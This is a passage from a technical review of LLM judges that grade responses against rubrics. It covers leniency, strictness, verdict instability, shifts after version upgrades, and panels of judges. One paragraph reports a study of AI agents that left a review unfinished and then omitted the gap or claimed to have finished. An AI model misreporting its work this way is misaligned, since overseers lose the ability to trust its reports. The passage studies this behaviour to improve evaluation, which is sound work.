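Joint grading is also much riskier when outputs are long. Peng and colleagues tested joint grading with six judges on a fifth of the benchmark. With four criteria per call, the judges' scores on the reports changed by −1.9 to +0.8 points. On the trajectories, grading five criteria per call lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 31.6 points and GLM-5.1's by 35.4. The test included only about 30 violated coding criteria, so the exact losses are uncertain, but every judge did worse on them with four or five criteria per call. The finding that current judges do equally well with separate and joint grading therefore shouldn't be applied to coding agents.

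The human score for coding averages two groups, and GPT-5.4 scored above the internal group (86.2%) but below the hired annotators (94.8%). Both groups also helped to set the gold labels, which favours them in the comparison with automated judges. The coding half has only 145 violated criteria. If the tool use category has a proportional share of these, about 16, a single missed violation lowers a judge's score in that category by three points.

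RuVerBench probably also leaves out some of the difficulty of real grading. Before labelling, the researchers removed about 6% of the criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given.

### Judges from the second half of 2026

None of the three benchmarks includes a judge released since June 2026. The best available figures for newer ones on yes-or-no criteria come from Rao and Callison-Burch, who ran their three judges in September 2026. With separate grading, plain accuracy was:

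| Judge | Chemistry answers | Medical replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 79.6% |

These scores are well below those on RuVerBench's reports, even though the judges are newer and the texts are short. Noisier labels may be part of the reason. The chemistry labels come from teaching assistants' marking, and the medical ones from a majority of raters who didn't always agree. Peng and colleagues had two groups label everything and then rechecked each disagreement. Label noise alone can make a judge look ten points worse, so accuracy figures from different datasets are hard to compare.

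Another study from September gives a minimum error rate that doesn't depend on human labels. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the same 454 medical criteria, and all three agreed on 81.5%. At least one of them must have been wrong on each of the other 18.5%, so their average error rate was at least 18.5%/3, or about 6%. The true rate could be much higher, because all three can agree on a wrong answer.

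### Judges miss violations more than they reject good work

In *IF-RewardBench*, every judge had a lower F1 for violated constraints than for met ones. That alone doesn't show that judges are lenient, because 74.6% of the constraints were met, and F1 is lower for the rarer kind even when a judge is equally accurate on both. A judge that correctly identified 85% of each kind would score 0.89 on met constraints and 0.74 on violated ones.

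The two F1 scores and the share of constraints met are enough to work out roughly what each judge's recalls were:

| Judge | Pass recall | Violation recall |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93% | 17% |

These are estimates, because the calculation treats the F1 scores as if they were computed over all the verdicts at once, while Wen and colleagues averaged them over instructions. Even so, all four rows have almost the same pass recall, and good and bad judges differ almost entirely in how many violations they catch. People also miss a fair number of violations.

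*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, October 2025) reports a more extreme case. Fourteen models judged whether feedback on students' faulty Python programs was valid. Most of them recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so their overall accuracy still looked high. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but recognised the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%. These models are now old, and the task is specialised.

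Newer judges still accept a lot of bad work. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (September 2026), judges decided whether code patches from 35 AI agents fixed the intended problem. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40.0% of failed patches, compared with 65.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 66.0% for GPT-5 mini. Judging a whole patch is harder than judging most single criteria. On the same coding problem, the judges were more likely to accept a failed patch if it came from an agent that solved more problems overall. As in *IF-RewardBench*, better systems seem to make mistakes that are harder to spot.

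Leniency matters especially when a rubric mainly lists faults, because a judge that overlooks them gives a high score to a response that deserves a low one. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (July 2026) used such a rubric and found that four of its five judges were more lenient than experts. GPT-5.4 came closest to the experts.

### When judges are too strict

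A judge that is lenient on one kind of material may be strict on another. Peng and colleagues read through the errors of three leading judges and found that GPT-5.4 was strict on coding trajectories, often treating optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was permissive and Claude was strict.

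In a small example from November 2026, *EJAI* (2026) used GPT-4o and a newer judge, GPT-6 Astra, to check whether sources supported the claims in AI-written answers. In the sample that people also checked, GPT-6 Astra flagged 18 claims that GPT-4o did not, and both human raters had accepted 15 of them. Eleven of those 15 involved the same issue, so GPT-6 Astra could have read the rules unusually on one point instead of being strict in general.

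Judges also tend to be harsh when they mark on a scale. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), 11 of 12 judges gave lower marks than people did to essays scored from 0 to 1,000. However, the judges were too generous to the weakest essays. On average, they marked the weakest fifth 62 points higher than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Errors in the human marks would produce some of this pattern even with a perfect judge.

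Because of these differences, a test of a judge has to report both recalls. *trajectory-judge* (September 2026) includes a judge with 8 billion parameters that flagged 99% of faulty agent records but also flagged all of the records with no fault.

### Why judges miss violations

Peng and colleagues found that judges often accept partial evidence. One criterion required a table row to include a study's title, a statistical test and a measure of industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that was on the right subject but gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead. Lee and colleagues allow for cases like this in MCJudgeBench with a third label, "partial".

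Omissions are hard to spot because there is nothing in the text to point at. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (October 2026) tested judges with planted errors in explanations of software vulnerabilities. Simple programs caught missing steps that the judges overlooked, and the paper suggests that fluent writing around a gap hides it. So in the café email, a judge is more likely to notice a wrong date than a missing instruction to hand in keys.

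Judges can also identify a failure and still give credit. In *RealMath-Eval* (June 2026), some judges named the key error in a student's proof and then gave the proof more marks than the expert did. These judges had already found the error, so they needed a clearer rule about how many marks to deduct for it. This is one reason to include an example of a failing answer in the criterion.

In long conversations, the judge may check the wrong rule. *CompliBench* (April 2026) asked judges to find where customer-service agents had broken company guidelines. In 70.3% of the cases where GPT-5 missed a violation, it did so because the agent's behaviour looked like part of a different stage of the procedure, where it would have been acceptable. Rubric grading should reduce this error by giving the judge the criterion, but the judge still has to find the part of the response it applies to.

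Missing evidence causes other errors. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (November 2026), judges checked answers that cited out-of-date technical documents. Given both the old document and its replacement, GPT-5.5 caught 46 of 48 faults, Gemini 43 and Claude 37. In a smaller pilot where Gemini saw only the citation, it found something wrong with all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason for only 11.

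The catch rates in that study may also be high partly because the faults were planted. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), also from November, planted errors in records of medical AI agents, and a majority vote of its judges caught 87% of them. *SEQUOR* (2026), from May, tested judges on answers that models had written to break a constraint. Deliberate violations are likely to be more obvious than the near misses that models produce when they are trying to comply. A team that tests its judge only on planted faults may overestimate how many real faults the judge will catch.

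### Asking for stricter verdicts

Telling a judge what kind of failure to look for can help a lot. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), from November 2025, tested three prompts for finding errors in written reasoning:

| Prompt | Omissions caught | False alarms on correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| General | 31% | 20% |
| Lists the types of error | 79% | 20% |
| Focuses on omissions | 90% | 50% |

Listing the types of error did not increase false alarms. When the judge focused on omissions, it caught a few more of them, but it also flagged half of the correct reasoning and became worse at finding other kinds of error.

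Telling a judge to be strict in general is less reliable. Peng and colleagues told judges to pass a criterion only if the output satisfied it explicitly and completely. On coding trajectories, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A stricter prompt probably helps a judge that is too lenient and harms one that is already about right, so it makes sense to measure both recalls before changing the prompt.

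### The hardest types of criteria

Pan and colleagues sorted RubricEval's criteria into 13 types. They reported the plain accuracy of GPT-4o, o3-mini, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B on each type, with the easy and hard sets combined. The table shows the average of the four judges' accuracies.

| Type | What the response has to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Do the task or produce the item requested | 75% |
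| Role | Write as a particular character | 76% |
| Quality | Meet a standard such as clarity | 76% |
| Topic | Stay on a particular subject | 77% |
| Format | Follow a layout or template | 78% |
| Conditions | Act correctly on an "if" | 79% |
| Inclusion | Include particular content | 79% |
| Language | Follow rules on language or grammar | 80% |
| Quantity | Keep to a number or length | 81% |
| Exclusion | Leave out particular content | 81% |
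| Style | Use a particular tone or style | 81% |
| Order | Put items in a particular order | 81% |
| Earlier turns | Take account of the conversation so far | 82% |

Most of the types at the top leave room for interpretation. Format is an exception, and Pan and colleagues suggest checking it with code. The differences between types are small, though, and the differences between judges are larger. On order, for example, GPT-4o scored 61.3% and GPT-OSS-120B scored 94.7%.

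The filtering probably makes the types of criteria look more alike than they are. If judges nearly always agree about whether a keyword appears, the filtering removed most keyword criteria and left unusually tricky ones.

Wen and colleagues, who didn't filter their criteria this way, found a clearer pattern. Judges did best on numbers and formatting. They did worst, and fell furthest behind people, on style and on constraints that require the response to suit a role or situation. Sequences of tasks and conditional constraints were harder for judges than constraints that simply apply together.

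Other studies also find that judges do better on facts than on matters of opinion:

- **Image captions.** In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), from October, judges decided whether captions supported, contradicted or left out particular details. Their kappa with people was between 0.89 and 0.92, close to the 0.94 between people. Contradictions were the hardest of the three for the judges.
- **Legal reasoning.** In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), from August, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched people on 96% to 98% of labels for whether a step of legal reasoning was present. Their ratings of how good the reasoning was correlated with people's at only 0.16 to 0.33.

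The legal experts barely agreed with each other about quality either. On comprehensiveness, alpha was 0.09 among the experts and 0.41 among the judges. When people disagree this much, there isn't a reliable standard for the judge to meet, so a low correlation reflects the criterion as much as the judge.

In some *IF-RewardBench* instructions, the system prompt conflicts with the user's request and should take priority. When judges compared whole responses to these instructions, most preferred responses that obeyed the user. DeepSeek-V3.2's tau was −0.474 and GLM-4.6's was −0.568, so they got the order wrong much more often than right. GPT-5 mini did best, at only 0.211. A rubric can prevent some of these errors by stating which instruction takes priority.

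## Whether verdicts change when nothing relevant has changed

A judge's verdict can change when a developer repeats the same request, rewords or rearranges the grading prompt, or rewords the response without changing any gold label. Suppose a judge decides that the café email avoids blaming anyone, then decides the opposite when the developer resends the request unchanged. One of the two verdicts must be wrong, and the developer can tell this without a gold label. The same is true if the verdict changes after the developer moves the criteria above the email in the prompt, or changes "We expect to reopen on Saturday" to "We should be open again on Saturday".

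### MCJudgeBench

Lee and colleagues measured all three kinds of instability on the same criteria in MCJudgeBench (May 2026), the source of the fox example. The benchmark has 141 instructions, 100 from InFoBench and 41 from ComplexBench, with 653 constraints. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote a response to each instruction, because a stronger model would have broken too few constraints. People labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no". For a tenth of the instructions, three annotators labelled the constraints independently and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88).

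A language model then tried to reword each response in two ways, by changing some phrasing and by rearranging the content. People checked all 282 attempts and kept the 201 that left every label unchanged. Some responses can't be reworded, such as one that consists only of "R-rated". One version of the fox response swaps its two sentences. Another begins "Sunlight shimmers on a tranquil pond", which puts an "e" into a sentence that had none. The gold label is still "no", but the violation may now be easier to spot, so a rewording that keeps every label the same can still change how hard the response is to judge.

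The judges graded all of a response's constraints in one call. Lee and colleagues calculated these inconsistency rates:

- Five runs: the judge grades everything five times at a temperature of 1. *Temperature* is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The rate is the share of constraints on which the five verdicts are not all the same.
- Two runs: the share of all pairs of those runs that disagree. If four runs say "yes" and one says "no", the constraint counts fully towards the five-run rate, but only 4 of its 10 pairs disagree.
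- Prompt: the temperature is 0, so the model should always choose the likeliest next word. The researchers change the order of the constraints (a form of rubric interference), their formatting, or the order of the prompt's sections. The rate is the share of verdicts that differ from those under the original prompt.
- Response: the same comparison, using the 201 reworded responses.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Five runs | Two runs | Prompt | Response |
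|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.850 | 0.31 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.821 | 0.607 | 5.7% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.775 | 0.592 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 0.809 | 0.616 | 14.7% | 7.4% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
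| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.9% | 1.6% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.855 | 0.518 | 7.4% | 3.6% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 0.836 | 0.569 | 14.8% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2% | 12.8% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.770 | 0.441 | 35.4% | 18.1% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

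Across five runs, 5.2% of verdicts changed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, 14.7% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and 35.4% for Llama 3.2 3B. These rates look high beside the last two columns partly because five runs give a verdict more chances to change, so the two-run rate is a fairer comparison. Between two runs, Sonnet with reasoning changed 2.5% of its verdicts when the prompt stayed the same and 6.2% when it changed, even though the repeated runs used a higher temperature.

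Lee and colleagues tested four judges with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four but made three much less stable across runs. Haiku's rate of inconsistent verdicts over five runs rose from 2.9% to 14.1%. This may be because a judge that writes an analysis makes many random word choices before its verdict, and an early choice can affect what follows.

Every judge was least reliable on "partial". Most judges marked partly met constraints "yes" more often than "partial", so a response often got full credit for doing only part of what a constraint required.

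Rewording the prompt made some right verdicts wrong and some wrong verdicts right, and these changes mostly offset each other. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, 6.0% of verdicts changed in one direction or the other, and 58% of those changes were from right to wrong. The largest net change in any judge's accuracy was about two percentage points, for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Llama often stopped returning readable output when the prompt was reworded. Counting those failures as changes raises the rate at which its verdicts changed from 10.5% to 27.6%.

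### The always-yes baseline

Of the 653 gold labels, 555 are "yes", so a judge that always answered "yes" would have an accuracy of 0.850, higher than eight of the eleven real set-ups in the table, and its verdicts would never change. Its macro-F1 would be only about 0.31, compared with 0.441 for the worst real set-up, because its F1 would be 0.92 on "yes" and 0 on both "partial" and "no".

The eight judges are still no worse than having no judge, because they can catch violations even though they lose accuracy whenever they call a met constraint "partial". Macro-F1 is a better guide than accuracy here, but it is imprecise because a third of it depends on only 33 "partial" labels. The gap between Sonnet's 0.637 and GPT-5.2's 0.616 could easily be due to chance.

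### Repeated runs at temperature 0

A grader can change its verdicts between identical runs even at temperature 0, a setting that many developers assume prevents this. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0, without changing the model version. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts where the judge picks the better of two responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. The likely cause, which Ayyagari did not test, is that servers process many customers' requests together, and small rounding differences depend on what else is in the batch.

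Verdicts changed mostly in close comparisons. Among comparisons where Gemini's verdict changed at least once, it changed about 40% of the time. Gemini's ranking of ten models was much steadier, with the same models in the top group in every run, whatever cutoff Ayyagari used. The two Sonnet judges' rankings were less stable, and their top three or top five differed between about half of all pairs of runs.

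*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of Arena-Hard outcomes changed on a rerun, while the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. That rate is high partly because the two models compared were nearly tied.

Verdicts on single responses seem to be steadier. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 read 774 records of AI agents that had left a review unfinished and judge whether each agent admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or claimed to have finished. Over eight runs, Opus gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. In 43 of the 69 split cases, the runs disagreed on whether the agent had claimed to be finished or just hadn't mentioned the gap. A clearer definition might settle many of these.

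Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern with Jev, a judge that gives each verdict a probability. They ran it five times on their chemistry answers, and 2.9% or 3.3% of verdicts changed at least once, depending on the question format. Every change was on a criterion that Jev rated, on average, between 40% and 60% likely to be met.

Taking a majority vote over several runs removes some of this noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared pairs of responses and found that the majority needed 11 runs, on average, to match the verdict from 50 runs with 95% probability. Closer calls need more runs. If a judge gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, the majority of three runs will match that verdict 97% of the time. If the judge gives it 75% of the time, nine runs are needed for the majority to match it 95% of the time. At 60%, the majority of nine runs will match it only 73% of the time.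 Most criteria therefore need few runs, but borderline ones need so many that it may be cheaper to ask a person.

### Rewording the grading prompt

If a judge changes its verdict after the developer rewords the prompt, it might have changed anyway. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, allow for this by also sending each prompt twice without any change:

cost of rewording = agreement between identical prompts − agreement between different wordings

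One study tested 25 judges on 880 items. In one pair of prompts, judges decided whether a statement was "factually correct" under the first prompt and "accurate" under the second. Kimi K3 agreed with itself on 99.2% of factual items when the prompt was identical and 94.8% when the wording differed, so rewording lowered agreement by 4.4 points.

The average drop was 5.7 points for these yes-or-no questions and 18.1 points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Ratings remained the least stable task even with the scale collapsed to two levels, which is another reason to prefer yes-or-no criteria. But nobody independently confirmed that the paired prompts call for exactly the same judgment, and a small change in meaning would make a good judge look unstable.

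The subtraction can also make a noisy judge look less sensitive to rewording than it is. DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with itself on only 74.2% of coherence ratings when the prompt was identical and 72.0% when it was reworded. The drop was only 2.2 points, but agreement was already low and had little room to fall. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded from their averages any judge that agreed with itself less than 90% of the time on that task.

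Rewording the criterion itself can also change the verdict, even when the meaning stays the same. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote 12 criteria for Korean support conversations, each in two pairs of equivalent forms. One pair stated the criterion positively and negatively, and the other stated it with an "if" and with an exception. With an English rubric, six low-cost judges gave different verdicts on the positive and negative forms in 12.1% of cases, and on the other pair in 11.0%. With a Korean rubric, the figures were 14.1% and 14.9%.

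If the positive and negative English forms mean exactly the same thing, the judges' average error rate across the two must therefore have been at least 6%, half of 12.1%. Claude wrote all the materials, and no person checked them before the experiment.

In one case, a Korean criterion said that the counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, but it applied the rule backwards and marked the criterion as violated. It got the positive version right. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 5.5 gave different verdicts on the positive and negative forms in 3.5% of the short test conversations with a Korean rubric and in none with an English one. A stronger judge may make this mistake less often, but writing criteria positively avoids it at no extra expense.

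### Reordering and paraphrasing a rubric

Reordering a rubric can also affect scores on a scale. In *RULERS*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini grade two sets of essays and one set of summaries with three versions of each rubric: the original, one that listed the score levels from lowest to highest instead of highest to lowest, and a paraphrase. With an ordinary prompt, reversing the levels made the model's scores agree much less with human scores, especially on ASAP 2.0, a set of argumentative essays. The effect of paraphrasing varied from task to task.

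Their remedy, also called RULERS, has a model turn the rubric into a fixed checklist before grading starts. The judge scores each item 0, 1 or 2 and supplies quotations as evidence. A program checks that the quotations appear in the text, and a final step adjusts the scores to match the spread of human scores. Reversing the levels made little difference with this method.

Fixing the checklist in advance explains only a small part of how well RULERS agrees with people. On ASAP 2.0, agreement measured by weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.728 with the full method, 0.699 when the judge interpreted the rubric afresh for each essay, and 0.264 without the final adjustment. Agreement with people is also an indirect test of stability, because it can stay the same while individual scores change in both directions, as accuracy often did in MCJudgeBench.

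### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

A judge that relied too much on the wording of a criterion might give much the same verdict whatever the response said. To look for signs of this, Bagaria and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B judge four models' responses to HealthBench conversations, then trained a small classifier to predict the verdicts from the text of the criteria alone. On criteria held back from training, the classifier's balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the responses. Criteria that the judge marked as violated tended to be longer and to contain words such as "not" and "fail".

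This result could arise without any fault in the judge, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Almost any café email will be calm, but fewer will include all three tasks and the Sunday deadline. A classifier could learn this from the criteria and predict even a perfect judge's verdicts. Bagaria and colleagues found the same effect on a second benchmark, ResearchRubrics, but its criteria also vary in difficulty, so the finding doesn't rule out this explanation. Training the same classifier on human verdicts would be a better test. If it predicted those equally well, there would be no reason to attribute the effect to a flaw in the judge.

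Bagaria and colleagues ran the flip tests to separate the two explanations. With the altered responses, the verdict flipped the right way in 37.7% of pairs and the wrong way in 17.8%. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give 25% in each direction, so the judge was using the response, but not very well.

The test that reversed the criterion is harder to interpret. With Gemma's responses, the judge marked both the original criterion and its reverse as violated in 82.4% of cases. Both verdicts could often be correct. If one criterion requires the response to recommend ibuprofen and the other requires it to advise against ibuprofen, a response that never mentions the drug fails both. The results show that this small judge is unreliable, but not how much of that is due to the wording of the rubric.

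### Estimating the reliability of a single verdict

An average instability rate doesn't tell a developer which verdicts to distrust. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk that a particular majority decision is wrong, without using gold labels. Their method needs several judges and the probability that each one gives to its verdict. A statistical model predicts each judge's probability from those of the others, and the method looks for three warning signs:

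- U: the judges as a group are close to evenly split or unsure.
- C: individual judges are unsure, or their probabilities don't match what the others' would predict.
- S: the probabilities shift when the two responses swap places or the judging instructions change.

Each sign becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, based on how unusual it is among other items, and the three combine into one score:

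risk = 1 − [(1 − U)(1 − C)(1 − S)]^(1/3)

For one LLMBar item, the percentiles were 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, which gives a risk score of 0.79, and the majority verdict was wrong. On an item from another dataset, all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict, so checking for disagreement would not have revealed the error. But their probabilities shifted so much when the responses swapped places that the risk score was 0.97.

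The average improvement was modest. Across five datasets, a wrong decision had a higher risk score than a right one 70.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best simple measure of uncertainty. Of the half of decisions that the method rated safest, 14.7% were wrong, compared with 17.4% for the simple measure. The datasets mostly involve choosing between two answers, so the method may work differently on single criteria. A team with one judge can use a cruder version of the idea by grading everything twice, changing the order of the criteria the second time, and having a person check each verdict that changes.

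### A short stability test

A team can test its own grader on about 300 criteria with gold labels, including as many violated ones as it can find:

1. Fix the model version, rubric, prompt and settings, and grade everything five times. Record how often two runs disagree.
2. Change the order and formatting of the criteria, then reword them without changing their meaning. Grade each version twice, and compare the disagreement between versions with the disagreement between identical runs.
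3. Reword the responses, have a person confirm that every gold label still holds, and grade them again.
4. Report the changes separately for met and violated criteria. Count unreadable outputs as failures.
5. Run the flip test on some of the responses as well. An always-yes judge passes the first three steps perfectly and fails this one.

If 5% of 300 verdicts change, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points either way, so a small difference between judges is little evidence that one is more consistent. The team should repeat the test whenever the provider upgrades the model, since an upgrade can shift scores even if the rubric stays the same.

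The first three steps test only whether a judge repeats its verdicts, so a judge can do well on them and still be wrong. In MCJudgeBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning changed its verdict on 5.2% of constraints over five runs, but 17.2% of its verdicts in the main test were wrong. Even if every constraint where its verdict changed was among its errors, it probably got about 12% of constraints wrong in all five runs, and a majority vote would not have corrected any of those.

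## Whether a stronger judge or a panel of judges helps

The evidence on whether the choice of judge matters seems to conflict. On RubricEval's hard cases, judges' balanced accuracy ranged from about 56% to 85%, and in one set-up the choice of judge changed the same model's score by 25 points. But Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found that the choice among several judges made almost no difference when grading a set of exam answers. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the judges were given, since most of Lin's questions came with an official answer.

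### Grading exam answers

Lin used 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national exams, in subjects from Chinese to chemistry. An expensive model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first extracted a rubric for each question from the exam boards' files, including the official answer and marking criteria where the board had published them. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, which gave six sets of answers. Lin added a blank set and a set of the official answers. Each of the six combinations of model and effort level then graded all eight sets three times, for a total of 3,456 grades.

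Extra reasoning improved the models' answers but not their grading. Luna's answers earned 0.790 of full marks at low effort and 0.934 at high effort. When the same models acted as judges, more effort changed the average mark they gave by at most 0.006. Two stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave much the same marks as the cheap ones.

Lin measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

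ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between judges + remaining variance)

The variance between judges reflects how much they differ in overall strictness, and the remaining variance reflects how much they disagree about particular answers. An ICC of 1 means that every judge would give an answer the same score, and an ICC near 0 means that the score depends on who graded it. In this study, differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance, differences in strictness for 0.2%, and disagreements about particular answers for 4.3%.

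The ICC also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Suppose the judges' marks are typically off by 0.06 of full marks. If the answers typically differ from the average by 0.2, the ICC is 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.06²), or 0.92. If they differ by only 0.04, the ICC falls to 0.31, although the judges are no worse. Lin's 95.6% is partly due to pooling answers to 24 questions, since a hard question on which every model scores badly adds to the variance between answers.

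### What the official answer adds

Lin then had the six judges regrade 12 of the questions with parts of the rubric missing.

| What the judge could see | ICC |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria had no measurable effect. Removing the official answer as well raised the average score by 0.074 of full marks, and judges that reasoned more now did better. The judges could still separate good answers from bad ones on a maths question they could solve themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread of marks fell to about a third of its earlier size. Without the answer, a judge has to work out the solution before it can grade, so a more capable model has an advantage.

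This doesn't show that criteria are useless, because only five of the 12 questions clearly separated the six sets of answers, and three were writing tasks with no official answer. The judges' marks for the six sets of essays differed by no more than 4% of full marks, whether or not the judges had a detailed rubric.

Open instructions are usually more like the essays, because there is no official version of something like the café email. A criterion that gives the closure dates works like an official answer, since the judge only has to compare them with the dates in the email. A better judge can help more with a criterion like "Is the tone calm?", where the judge has to decide what counts as calm.

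Lin also had no human raters. The judges gave the blank answers zero every time and the official answers 99% of full marks on average, so they recognised the two extremes. That doesn't show that an examiner would agree with their marks for the answers in between, because all the judges could be making the same mistake.

Human labels do support part of the result. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting write criteria for long reports and label whether each report met them. Many of the criteria contain the answer, such as one requiring a report to state that breaking a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. Macro-F1 rose from 67.9% with GPT-4.1 nano to 76.4% with GPT-4.1 mini, but was 76.3% with the full GPT-4.1. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.2% and cost $41.46 to run. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model,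 scored 78.7% for $0.70, though Wang and colleagues chose its reasoning effort for each subject after seeing results on the same data. With criteria like these, paying for a stronger judge brings little improvement once the judge is good enough.

### Strictness and upgrades

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the August 2026 audit of essay marking, shows how far judges can differ without an official answer. Twelve judges each marked 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. The variance splits up very differently from Lin's:

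| Source of variance | Exam answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between answers | 95.6% | 60.2% |
| Strict and lenient judges | 0.2% | 16.7% |
| Disagreement about particular answers | 4.3% | 15.3% |
| Changes when a judge repeats a grade | averaged out | 7.8% |

Correlation with human marks doesn't reveal these differences in strictness, because subtracting 200 points from every mark a judge gives would leave its correlation unchanged. All 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. On a second set of essays, in English, two trained people differed in average strictness by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

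Strictness matters less if a team only wants to know which of two systems is better and uses the same judge for both. It matters a great deal if there is a pass mark, or if the team compares this month's scores with last month's and has changed the judge in between. The audit covered five changes of version:

| Change of judge | Shift in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
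| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |

The largest shift in scores was 13% of the scale, even though the essays were the same. The direction was also unpredictable, since one Sonnet upgrade made the judge more lenient and the next made it much stricter. Users can't always keep the old version, as the provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 in the middle of the study.

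The simplest remedy is to have people mark a few essays, work out how far the judge's average is from theirs, and adjust all its marks by that amount. Before adjustment, the judges' typical error (root mean square) was 191 points. It fell to 167 with 10 human-marked essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Most of the gain came from the first 10, because the adjustment corrects only a judge's overall strictness and leaves its disagreements with people about particular essays.

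Those disagreements still affect many pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, the strictest of the cheap judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After an adjustment based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The human marks came from online practice platforms and contain errors, so some of the decisions counted as wrong may have been right.

Regrading a fixed set of essays after each judge upgrade can catch these shifts in strictness. A set of 20 essays would detect each of the four largest shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays. An adjustment made for one rubric may not suit another. Asking for one overall mark instead of five separate ones also changed how strict some judges were.

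### Agreement between judges

People without human labels may treat disagreement between judges as a sign that the rubric is unclear, and rewrite it until the judges agree. Han and Kim tested this approach in *Agreement Without Alignment*, using five judges and three datasets with human ratings: news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and casual chat (USR). The experiment took 129,770 requests. They recorded their hypotheses and tests before the main grading began, so they couldn't choose the analysis to suit the results.

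The procedure didn't use the human ratings. Claude Opus 5.5 split the rubrics for the summaries and chats into smaller clauses but left the medical criteria unchanged. The five judges applied every clause to a set of practice items. Opus then rewrote the clauses they disagreed on most, using the disputed items and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it added examples that all five judges had passed or all five had failed.

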